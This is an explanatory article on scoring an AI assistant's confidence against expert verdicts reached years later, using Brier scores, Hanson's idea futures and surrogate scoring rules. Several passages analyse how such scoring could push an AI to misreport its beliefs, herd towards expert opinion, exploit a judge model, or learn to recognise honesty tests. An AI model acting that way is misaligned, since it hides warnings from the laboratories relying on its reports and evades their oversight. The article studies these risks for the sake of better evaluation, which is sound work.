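# Later expert consensus as a standard for scoring AI confidence

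## What does it mean to score an AI's confidence against later expert opinion?

Delayed consensus scoring is a proposed way to check an AI system's confidence on questions that have no answer key. Someone records the probability the system gives a claim today, waits some years, and then scores that probability against the view experts have settled on. The method would mainly be used in AI safety research, where many important claims are about AI systems nobody has built yet. Earlier related ideas include the betting markets on scientific questions proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, and the arithmetic comes from weather forecasting.

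Suppose a laboratory has a new training method that makes its current models less likely to deceive users. It asks an AI research assistant whether the method will still work on more capable models, and the assistant puts the probability of failure at 80%. The laboratory has to decide whether to build on the method or look for another, so it wants to know how far to trust that estimate. Nobody can check it today, because the more capable models do not exist. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that researchers can reliably test safety methods only on models weaker than humans, and that these models' misbehaviour is often easy to catch. Methods that pass those tests may not work on models beyond human level.

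Under delayed consensus scoring, the laboratory records the claim, the assistant's confidence of 0.8 and a date, say 2032. On that date, a group of experts judges whether the technique failed, and their verdict stands in for the missing answer. The assistant scores 0.04 if they uphold the claim and 0.64 if they reject it, with lower scores being better.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability is hard to fault. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound, since about three in ten such days should be dry. A long run of forecasts is easier to check for calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often claims turn out true. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability turn out true.

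The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a comparison of this kind for 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It rained 7% of the time when forecasters had put the chance below 20%, and half the time when they had put it at 80% or more. The forecasts were informative, since rain was more common when the stated chance was higher, but those of 80% or more were far too confident.

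Calibration alone is a weak standard, though. If six in ten safety techniques fail on more capable models, an assistant that gave every technique a 60% chance of failing would be perfectly calibrated, but its advice would be useless because it wouldn't help anyone tell which techniques will fail. A good forecaster also has to distinguish between cases and give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 when the evidence allows. Statisticians call this sharpness, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the aim of forecasting as maximizing sharpness while staying calibrated.

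The Brier score rewards both. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The assistant's 0.8 therefore scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Many forecasting researchers still do the same. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. The actual forecasts did better, at just under 0.10, because they distinguished wet occasions from dry ones.

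Brier chose this formula to keep forecasters from "playing the system". He wrote that under many scoring schemes, forecasters find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. A proper scoring rule removes that temptation because a forecaster's expected score is best when it reports the probability it really holds. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

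The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Let *q* be the probability the forecaster really holds and *p* the one it reports. By its own lights, the claim will turn out true with probability *q*, for a score of (1 − *p*)², and false with probability 1 − *q*, for a score of *p*². The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The report *p* appears only in the first term, (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true confidence, *q*. The second term comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty, and only better evidence can reduce it. For an assistant whose true confidence is 80%, the totals are as follows.

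| Reported probability | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Squaring the distance between report and outcome matters because the plain distance would reward the assistant for feigning certainty. If the assistant's actual confidence is 0.8, its expected penalty under the plain distance is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 for reporting 0.8, but only 0.20 for reporting 1.0. Gneiting and Raftery give the closely related linear score as an example of a rule that is intuitively appealing but not proper.

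The table also shows that overstating 0.8 as 0.9 worsens the expected score by only 0.01. Luck has a much larger effect on the score for any one claim, so a useful record needs many claims. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, advise organisers who want to find skilled human forecasters to pose 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months. If developers train a language model on the score, training will favour whatever reports lower it, whether or not the model cares about its score.

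### When nobody holds the answer

The proof holds wherever the 1 or the 0 comes from. For rain, someone can look out of the window. For elections and share prices, the answer is known within months, and AI systems now do very well on questions of that sort. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found ten professional forecasters ahead of the ten best bots by a margin too small to be significant. It is still an open question how this success decays on other kinds of question, as Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

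The claim about the safety technique is one of those other kinds. Part of it is empirical and will become testable once the stronger models arrive. But if a stronger model then passes every test of honesty, someone still has to judge whether the technique worked or the model learned to recognise the tests. Bowkis and colleagues call such work a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgment about it is systematically flawed. More extreme cases are what *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls conceptual questions, such as whether a given AI system is conscious. These have no realistically obtainable ground truth (an answer established independently of the opinions being scored) and no widely accepted method for settling them.

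The Brier score compares a stated confidence, such as 0.8, with the true answer, so it can't be computed without ground truth. The most readily available substitute is what most experts think now. Calibrating an AI system to a majority vote is standard practice in machine learning when human labels disagree. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues against this practice. If six in ten experts expect a technique to fail, the majority vote is recorded as 1, and the system scores better by moving its confidence towards 100% even though the experts are divided. The paper proposes calibrating to the full distribution of expert answers instead. In its tests, the most flexible method of fitting to the majority label did worse than a simple one because it fitted the wrong target more closely.

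Expert majorities in AI safety can also be slim. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers to rate research proposals. At first, the researchers' preferences between proposals matched only 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Agreement rose to 68% after pairs of researchers discussed their differences, counting only judgments held with strong confidence. Of the disagreements, 23% came from different prior beliefs about empirical matters, such as how well a technique will generalise, which is almost exactly the laboratory's question. The assistant has also probably read today's majority view, so a high score may show little more than that it remembers the literature.

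Some researchers avoid scoring conclusions. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) test how closely a model's ratings of arguments match those of human experts, and whether its stated probabilities are consistent with one another. For instance, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than "A". This catches muddled reasoning, but it doesn't score a model's 80% confidence in a conclusion, since a set of beliefs can be consistent and wrong.

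Other people's forecasts can also stand in for the answer. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe measures that score each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's average, which suits questions whose answers are late or unobtainable. Reciprocal scoring, where forecasters predict another group's forecasts, and other peer prediction methods also use people's forecasts this way. These methods produce scores quickly, but the scores depend on what people believe now.

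A later experiment is the best substitute where one is possible. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers asked a model which of two competing research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks, then checked the answer against the measured results. Leading off-the-shelf models of the time did no better than guessing. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to more than 2,600 experimental records. Models in that study ranked untried changes markedly better when they had knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same setting. But an experiment can settle only what it measures. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if honesty tests do not reliably measure honesty, training a model to predict their results may be of little use. Anthropic, reporting on AI agents that improved a method for training strong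 models under weak supervision, notes that the task had a numerical measure of success, "unlike most of today's alignment research".

### Waiting for the experts

In delayed consensus scoring, a human judgment still has to supply the 1 or the 0, but it is made later because experts in 2032 should know more than experts today. By then people may have tried the technique on several generations of models, seen whether it worked, and argued about why. Scientists have often corrected their mistakes given time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon it.

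The delay also makes cheating harder, because an AI system cannot repeat a consensus from its training data if that consensus has yet to form. Epoch AI, a research group, makes the same point about ForecastBench, where models must give probabilities for events whose outcomes are still unknown and so cannot have leaked into their training data. The protection is partial, since a system can still guess the later consensus from current opinion.

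The aether also shows that a forecast's score can depend on when the verdict is taken. If a forecaster in 1870 had given the aether a 20% chance of existing, a verdict taken in 1880 would have scored that forecast 0.64, and one taken in 1920 would have scored it 0.04, though the physics had not changed. The scores differ because of a consensus reversal, in which experts reject a claim they had accepted or accept one they had rejected. A scheme that takes its verdict before a reversal penalizes forecasters who anticipated it. Experiments could correct the consensus in physics, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the usual process of error and correction is not safe to rely on in AI safety. An overly optimistic assessment, they argue, can lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

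Scoring an AI against later expert opinion might also teach it to herd, which means leaving out private evidence and reporting close to the prevailing opinion. Private evidence is information that a forecaster has and the experts at large do not yet have. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecaster who has read a relevant article in a language that few of the others know. If her score depends on matching their forecasts, and she suspects they have missed the article, she does better to ignore it. An AI assistant that had found a flaw in the safety technique would face a similar choice, though its incentive to herd would be weaker because the experts might also find the flaw before 2032. If the assistant herded, the laboratory would not get the warning it wanted, which nobody else could give.

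Finally, the experts of 2032 may not be independent of the system they are judging. AI agents already do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the agents' best methods for correcting known faults in models outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours to develop one. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to gradually take on a role like that of a funding body, reading and judging work produced by AI systems. They also expect errors in that work to cluster where human reviewers are least likely to notice them, and to recur across systems that share training data and methods. If the panel forms its view from studies written by the assistant or a closely related model, its verdict is contaminated, and the assistant could receive its score of 0.04 because those studies persuaded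 the panel.

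## How would such a scheme be run, and who has proposed or tried one?

Such a scheme needs clearly worded claims, judges to decide them, money to pay the judges, and a way to keep the judges careful. Hanson (1990) worked through these requirements for human scientists in *Could Gambling Save Science*, which the journal *Social Epistemology* published in 1995. He thought academia rewarded scientists for being popular and telling a good story, when it should reward them for being right. He proposed letting them bet on how a scientific controversy would eventually be resolved. Alfred Wegener, for example, could have bet on continental drift in 1915, and a group of geologists could have judged the bet a century later. Hanson called these markets "idea futures", after the futures markets where traders bet on the later price of corn.

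### How the bets work

Suppose John and Mary want to bet $5 each on whether it will rain on Monday. In Hanson's version, a bank sells Mary a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains and the other pays $10 if it doesn't, so the bank takes no risk. Mary keeps the second coupon and sells the first to John for $5, or to anyone who offers more. If rain coupons trade at $3.20, the market price implies a 32% chance of rain.

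Hanson calls these coupons contingent assets and writes them as "X if A", where A is one of several mutually exclusive answers to a question and X is whatever the traders stake. On a question that may take thirty years to settle, traders could stake shares in an investment fund instead of cash, so their stake would keep earning a return while they waited.

For a scientific question, an author writes the possible answers and a judging organisation agrees to choose between them at a later date. The judges may split their verdict. If they decide 98% in favour of A, the holder of a contract paying "X if A" receives 98% of X. Delayed consensus scoring can also use split verdicts. If the verdict is a number *v* between 0 and 1 and the assistant's stated confidence is *p*, the Brier score becomes (*p* − *v*)². An assistant that said 0.8 scores 0.01 when the panel settles on 0.9. The assistant gets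 the best expected score by reporting the average verdict it expects, by the same algebra as for a yes-or-no outcome.

Unlike a plain Brier score, a market also rewards people more for being right when others disagree. A trader who buys a coupon at 20% of its face value and turns out right makes a profit of four times the stake, while one who buys at 90% makes only a ninth of the stake. Hanson wanted this because someone who is right against the majority adds more information than someone who is right along with it. Confidence of 0.8 in a claim later judged correct gets a Brier score of 0.04, whether the other experts agreed or thought the claim absurd.

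Some questions never resolve. Hanson suggests adding "this question too vague to judge" to the list of answers, for judges to choose if no amount of study would decide between the others. Traders can then bet on the other answers on condition that one of them is chosen. He admits that this fails if opinions never converge and it never becomes clear that they won't. A deadline would force a judgment, though he says that has drawbacks too. He advises choosing questions close to direct observation, such as the angle of a chemical bond, and names religion, morals and the nature of consciousness as difficult cases. Some of the conceptual questions in AI safety are also far from direct observation.

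### Paying the judges and keeping them careful

Careful judging is expensive, and most bets are small. Hanson would pay the judges from the stakes, up to a fixed percentage. This gives traders a reason to sell before the judging date, which he compares to settling out of court. If the stakes are too small to cover the fee, he would hold what he calls an audit lottery.

Suppose John and Mary's market contains $10. The judges may take at most 10% of that, or $1, but a meteorologist charges $5 for a verdict. So the market bets its whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If the bet loses, every coupon becomes worthless and nobody needs a verdict. If it wins, every coupon is worth five times as much, and 10% of the pot pays the meteorologist. At fair odds the traders' average winnings are unchanged, apart from the fee, but the meteorologist judges only one such market in five. An organisation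 testing an AI could do much the same by recording many claims and drawing lots later to decide which ones a panel will study.

The judges might be lazy or corrupt, so Hanson proposes an appeals market, a second market on the same question with an independent group of judges who decide much later or for a much higher fee. When the first judges announce their verdict, a sum of up to a fixed fraction of their fee is used to buy coupons in the appeals market that pay out if the later judges agree. The first judges own these coupons and can sell them at once, but only at a loss, so a verdict they don't believe in will cost them money. The chain of appeals has to stop somewhere, and it works better against bribery and carelessness than against a mistake that the whole profession shares.

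### Hanson's critics and his replies

Hanson argues that people can bet on slow scientific questions because they can sell whenever they like, just as fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds without counting on living to ninety. He estimates that the price of a bet on a question that takes ten years to resolve would move about 1.5% a day, similar to a share's, which is enough to keep traders interested. He is less confident about longer questions, because news arrives slowly, the extra return for being right may be tiny when spread over decades, and a stubborn trader could keep the price wrong until everyone else gave up. His partial solution is to link big questions to smaller ones that research can settle sooner. An AI system's recorded probability can't be resold, so his main argument doesn't apply to delayed consensus scoring unless someone runs a market alongside it.

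On biased judges, he points out that traders choose which judges to bet under. If the same claim trades at 70% under one panel and 50% under another, the gap publicly shows that traders think one of the panels is biased. He also suggests using random juries of people who have never had a stake in the question, and waiting until the answer is so obvious that people would notice cheating.

*Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (Hanson, 1995) describes criticisms that three commentators made in *Social Epistemology*. Stephen Dukes doubted that a proper exchange could function with contracts as numerous and varied as junior academics' projects. Hanson answered that a sponsor could pay for an automatic trader that always offers to buy and sell. A researcher with new evidence could then profit even if nobody else took part, so the market would work as a kind of prize for information.

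Arthur Diamond thought the markets would work best on claims that depend little on any particular theory, since scientific progress can make old hypotheses meaningless. Hanson agreed, but replied that this might be a problem for every way of funding research. He also conceded that he was assuming a "fairly robust long-term convergence of opinion", which some people deny. The risk of claims losing their meaning is considerable in AI safety, and makes it harder to score an AI's confidence there. A claim recorded in 2026 about whether a training method prevents deception might make little sense in 2032 if developers by then train models in a quite different way.

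### Predicting a slower judgment

Hanson's design would take decades to test in full, but researchers have tried its central step, predicting what people will conclude after more thought, over periods of minutes and weeks. A careful judgment can take hours, so collecting millions of them to train an AI system is impractical, while quick judgments are easy to collect. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues asked whether a system could learn from many quick judgments and a few slow ones to predict what a person would say after thinking longer. Ought, one of the organisations behind the project, adds in its description, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, that such systems should stay well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks so that they can identify when to ask a human.

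More than 800 people gave probabilities on two kinds of question. Fermi questions called for a rough calculation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Participants answered within 15 seconds, could revise their answer over the next 60, and then had another 180. The other questions asked whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. For these questions, the time limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and participants could search the web. The correct answers came from professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact, and Evans and colleagues note that these are also human judgments, only especially slow ones. The researchers collected 18,577 judgments on 2,379 Fermi questions and 7,974 on 1,769 political statements.

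They then hid some of the slow judgments and had several algorithms predict them. Some of the algorithms work like those that recommend films by finding viewers with similar tastes. The table gives the mean squared error between the predicted and actual judgments; lower is better.

| Prediction method | Fermi questions | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Regression on all judgments of the same question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
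| The same regression, with very few slow judgments to learn from | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Predict that everyone gives the correct answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Predict people's average confidence, given the correct answer | 0.111 | 0.112 |

Always predicting 50% beats its usual Brier score of 0.25 here because the target is a person's stated probability, which is often near 50%. In the fourth row, which matters most for delayed consensus scoring, a system that knew every correct answer and assumed people would find it did much worse than always predicting 50%. The people in this study had only a few minutes, and a panel with years of evidence should be right more often. Still, knowing the correct answers was a poor guide to the participants' judgments until the system also knew how unsure they tended to be.

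Evans and colleagues were disappointed with their data and called it unlikely to be a good testing ground. The extra minutes improved people's answers less than they had hoped, so there was little slow judgment to predict. Differences in skill between participants were hard to tell from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the algorithms couldn't learn much from the wording. The regression, one of the best performers, used neither the question's text nor the identity of the person answering. They also tried language models, but had too little data to train them without overfitting, which means learning quirks of the examples that don't hold elsewhere.

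Language models have since become much better at this. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training one to predict expert ratings of arguments, using the dataset from Cooper and colleagues, which contains 951 critiques of positions on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on a few hundred of these ratings. Its errors in ranking unseen critiques fell on all five ways of dividing the data, closing about half of the gap to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In one division, the untrained model gave top marks to 29% of the worthless critiques written by AI models and 10% of those written by people. After training, it gave top marks to none. The gains persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't simply memorised phrasing. However, these ratings reflect what experts think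 now. The researchers also expect that a model trained to score well with such a judge would learn to exploit its weaknesses.

### Forecasting one researcher's conclusions

Another trial came closer to Hanson's arrangement because it had a named judge, a delay and payment for accuracy. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She chose ten historical claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that, before the industrial revolution, Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industry than the rest of Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and wrote down a first estimate of its accuracy. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research.

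The organisers picked eight of the ten claims at random for her to judge, and she spent six hours on them. Because the forecasters didn't know which eight she would judge, they had a reason to work on all ten. This is a modest version of the audit lottery, which lets one judge support forecasts on many more claims than she could study.

The average forecast of 19 people from forecasting circles scored about as well as giving 70% to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about as badly as giving 5% to such an event, and so did a second group, recruited from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The comparison between the two groups is rough, because the second put in less effort and didn't know who would be judging. Most of the improvement in the first group came from the first two forecasts on each question. The organisers estimated that a forecast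 from all 19 people cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly.

The organisers also tested whether the judge's verdicts would change on review. Van Nostrand spent three more hours on each of two claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the rest and judged them again. Her answers hardly changed. But eight claims and one judge are a small sample, and the verdicts weren't fully independent of the forecasts. To save her time, the organisers had given her the evidence that the forecasters collected, with their probabilities and opinions removed, to read before deciding. They acknowledged that this could make the forecasts partly self-fulfilling.

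### Recent attempts involving AI

The closest current project to delayed consensus scoring uses human forecasters, who make predictions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP, who regularly forecast AI's progress and effects. For one question, the experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030, then forecast what percentage of the panel will say at the end of 2030 that each description fits best. The panel's own answers five years later are therefore meant to settle these forecasts. The panel was still answering new surveys in spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

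The LEAP survey's wording caused confusion. It asked what share of panellists would vote "rapid", and the average answer was 23%, but the first version of the report presented this as the chance that experts gave to rapid progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that these are different quantities. For example, an expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think there is a 90% chance that most of the panel will vote "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. That expert should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. This also differs from the share of votes that the survey asked about. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question. The organisers corrected the report but defended the question, because people may disagree in 2030 about which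 scenario came true, and a vote gives the organisers something to score. titotal recommends asking for both the expert's own belief and a forecast of the panel's verdict, an approach that would also suit an AI system.

With language models, researchers have tried the recording step on questions that do have answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model listed 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures, leaving out the famous ones, and estimated its chance of solving each at between 50% and 99%. Copies of the model then worked on all of them. The researchers excluded eight that turned out to have been solved before the model gave its estimates, six of them in published papers it had missed when drawing up the list. Of the 87 clear problems that had still been open, the model solved nine, or about 10%, so it was badly overconfident.

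Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes a way to get long-range forecasts from AI systems that care only about rewards they will receive soon. Such a system might put little effort into a forecast that nobody can check for years. Developers would instead ask it to predict what it will predict at the next step, reward it for getting that right, and repeat this until the real answer arrives and can be used to score the last forecast. If expert opinion had to replace the real answer, the last forecast would be scored against the experts' verdict. Nobody appears to have run delayed consensus scoring in full on a language model, from sealing a probability to scoring it against an expert verdict years later.

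### A protocol for an AI system

Put together, these designs and trials suggest how the laboratory with the new training method could go about it.

1. Word the claim. "The method will fail on more capable models" leaves too much open. The laboratory should say which models count as more capable, how much deception counts as failure, and what evidence would settle the matter, with examples of borderline cases. It should also list two outcomes that cancel the claim: that it proved too vague to judge, and that nobody ever used the method on a stronger model.

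2. Seal and date the probability. The laboratory checks that the claim is still open, puts it to the assistant several times in the same words, and records the average. Alongside this it records the version of the model and the documents and tools it could use. As in titotal's proposal, it asks separately for the assistant's own belief and for its forecast of the verdict. An outside body keeps the record, so that nobody can quietly improve it later. On the same day, a group of experts gives its own probabilities for the claim.

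3. Name the panel and the date. Six years is long enough for people to change fields, so the laboratory may do better to fix a rule for choosing judges than a list of names. It decides now how to combine their opinions and what happens if they can't reach a verdict, for instance one postponement of two years and then cancellation. It also puts the money aside. If it has 500 claims and can afford 100 verdicts, it announces that it will draw lots in 2032.

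4. Take the verdict. The judges see the claim and the evidence gathered since, but not the assistant's probability. Each writes down an opinion before the panel discusses the claim. A second panel, with more time, judges a random tenth of the claims again, and part of the first panel's pay depends on how well the two agree.

5. Score. The assistant's score on each claim is (*p* − *v*)², using its forecast of the verdict. Subtracting this from the experts' score on the same claim shows whether it knew more than they did, which is the feature of Hanson's markets that a plain Brier score lacks. If the experts said 0.4 in 2026, the assistant said 0.8 and the panel fully upholds the claim, the experts score 0.36 and the assistant 0.04, a gain of 0.32. Had the experts also said 0.8, the gain would be zero. The subtraction leaves the assistant's best report unchanged, because it has no influence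 over what the experts said.

The laboratory should check calibration as well as the average score, which barely changes when the assistant reports a confidence of 0.8 as 0.9. If it does this on a hundred claims, and 0.8 is also the true frequency, the panel would uphold about 80 of them, but people would have expected 90 from the assistant's stated confidence. Chance would typically shift that count by only about four if the claims are independent. If forty of them depend on whether one family of training methods survives, the laboratory has far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

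## Does the score reward being right or predicting what experts will say?

The protocol above scores the assistant's forecast of the experts' verdict but not its own belief about the claim. If the laboratory asked for a single number and scored it against the verdict, the assistant would do best to give its forecast, even if it had been asked whether the claim was true. The difference between the forecast and the belief depends on how often the experts make mistakes.

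### How expert error changes the best report

Suppose the assistant has studied more evidence and is now 90% sure that the new training method will fail on more capable models. It also knows that, by the judging date, the experts accept 80% of true claims of this kind and 10% of false ones. As in titotal's example, the chance that the panel upholds the claim is the chance that it does so rightly plus the chance that it does so by mistake: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

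In general, let *p* be the probability that the assistant gives to the claim being true, *s* the chance that experts accept it if it is true, and *f* the chance that they accept it if it is false. The chance of acceptance, *a*, is

*a* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Acceptance determines whether the outcome is 1 or 0, so by the earlier proof an assistant that reports *r* has an expected score of (*r* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *r* equals *a*. The best report is the same under any other strictly proper scoring rule. The assistant can expect a score of 0.197 if it reports 0.73, and 0.226 if it reports the 0.9 it believes. The difference is small on one claim, but training on thousands of claims would favour the lower report.

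The gap could easily change a decision. If the laboratory drops any method with more than an 80% chance of failing, a report of 0.73 would lead it to keep a method that the assistant is 90% sure will fail. The assistant could report 0.73 without trying to deceive anyone, because 0.73 is the correct answer to the question being scored.

Expert error also makes calibration hard to judge. Suppose an assistant honestly reports 0.9 confidence on each of 100 claims, and 90 of them are true. If the experts accept 72 of the true claims and one of the false ones, only 73 count as correct and the assistant looks badly overconfident. The record would look the same if the panel made no mistakes and only 73 claims were true, so the laboratory can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the assistant is overconfident or the panel is slow to accept true claims.

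With these error rates, the best report always lies between 0.1 and 0.8, however strong the assistant's evidence is. Even if it had a proof that the method fails, which the experts might not follow, it would do best to report 0.8.

The gap between belief and best report is *p*(1 − *s*) − (1 − *p*)*f*, which never exceeds the larger of the experts' two error rates, 1 − *s* and *f*. If experts accept 98% of true claims (*s* = 0.98) and 2% of false ones (*f* = 0.02), an assistant that is 90% sure should report 0.884, which is close enough for most purposes. Whether real panels are this accurate depends on how often experts later reverse themselves.

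Larger errors can still be manageable if they are the same for every claim. A higher belief then always gives a higher report, so the laboratory can see which methods worry the assistant most. If the laboratory knows the error rates, it can also calculate the belief from the report. For example, a report of 0.73 gives a belief of (0.73 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.9.

The ranking can be wrong when experts accept some claims more readily than others. Suppose they are reluctant to believe that a popular training method fails, and accept this only half the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false. They want to believe that a cheap monitoring tool works, and accept this 95% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. An assistant that is 90% sure of the unwelcome claim should report 0.455. If it is 50% sure of the welcome claim, it should report 0.675. A laboratory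 that read these numbers as beliefs would wrongly conclude that the assistant was more confident in the welcome claim, and would be least likely to hear about problems that experts in its field are reluctant to accept.

### Correcting the score for known errors

If the laboratory knows the experts' error rates, it can change the score so that honesty pays again. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, give a formula for this, which takes any proper scoring rule and adjusts it for a noisy substitute for the answer. Write *B*₁ for the Brier score that a report would get if the claim were true, (1 − *r*)², and *B*₀ for the score if it were false, *r*². The corrected score is

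- [(1 − *f*)*B*₁ − (1 − *s*)*B*₀] / (*s* − *f*) if the experts accept the claim, and
- [*sB*₀ − *fB*₁] / (*s* − *f*) if they reject it.

For a report of 0.9, *B*₁ is 0.01 and *B*₀ is 0.81. With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, the assistant scores (0.009 − 0.162)/0.7 = −0.219 if the experts accept the claim and (0.648 − 0.001)/0.7 = 0.924 if they reject it. The ordinary Brier score can't go below zero. Here, the negative score is a bonus that offsets the heavy, undeserved penalty the assistant gets when the experts reject a true claim.

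If the claim is true, the experts accept it 80% of the time, and the average score is 0.8 × (−0.219) + 0.2 × 0.924 = 0.01. If it is false, they accept it 10% of the time, and the average is 0.1 × (−0.219) + 0.9 × 0.924 = 0.81. The assistant would have received the same scores from someone who knew the answer. The table compares the two possible reports for an assistant that is 90% sure.

| Report | Plain score if accepted | Plain score if rejected | Expected plain score | Corrected score if accepted | Corrected score if rejected | Expected corrected score |
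|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.073 | 0.533 | 0.197 | −0.059 | 0.599 | 0.119 |
| 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.226 | −0.219 | 0.924 | 0.090 |

The correction makes scores noisier. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the scores grows with 1/(*s* − *f*)², so it rises steeply as the verdict becomes less informative. For reports of 0.9 in this example, the laboratory would need about four and a half times as many claims to get an average as precise as it would with known answers. If the experts accepted 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, it would need nearly 70 times as many. When *s* = *f*, the verdict carries no information about the truth and the formula divides by zero.

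A wrong estimate of the error rates brings the distortion back. If the laboratory overestimates its experts and corrects for *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, the assistant's best report is (0.73 − 0.05)/0.9, or about 0.76, so the correction hardly helps. If the laboratory underestimates them and assumes that they accept only 70% of true claims, the same calculation gives 1.05. The assistant can't report more than 1, so it does best to claim certainty.

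Using an average rate for claims that differ has a similar effect. Suppose experts accept 95% of welcome truths and 65% of unwelcome ones, and the laboratory corrects all its scores for the average of 80%. An assistant that can tell the two kinds apart, and is 90% sure of one claim of each kind, would score best by reporting 1 for the welcome claim and about 0.71 for the unwelcome one. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the questions are of a similar kind, such as whether each study in one year's issues of a journal will replicate, and that the forecaster's evidence is related to the verdict only through the truth. But an AI system that has read most of what the panel's members have published would probably know which truths they tend to resist.

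Nobody has a table of error rates for AI safety experts, but a laboratory can sometimes work out the rates from how often judges agree. In the simplest case, three equally reliable judges examine each claim separately. Suppose 60% of the claims are true, and each judge accepts 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Any one judge will then accept 52% of all the claims, any two will both accept 38.8%, and all three will accept 30.8%. Liu and colleagues prove that only two solutions fit figures like these. One is the set of rates above, and the other is its mirror image, in which 40% of the claims are true and each judge accepts 10% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. To choose between them, the laboratory has to know whether more than half of its claims are true.

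The method works only if the judges err independently, which is doubtful in a small field. It compares experts with one another, so it can reveal individual carelessness but not an error they all share. If all three judges rely on the same mistaken theory and always agree, the equations give *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, as if the judges never made mistakes, and the correction disappears.

The approach did fairly well on real forecasts. Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 sets of human predictions, on subjects from geopolitics to art prices, using other participants' answers in place of the truth. On nine of the sets, the corrected scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the forecasters' actual accuracy, though they understated the true scores by around 20%. The researchers could check this because all the questions had known answers. A laboratory scoring claims about future AI systems could not check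 the method's assumptions this way.

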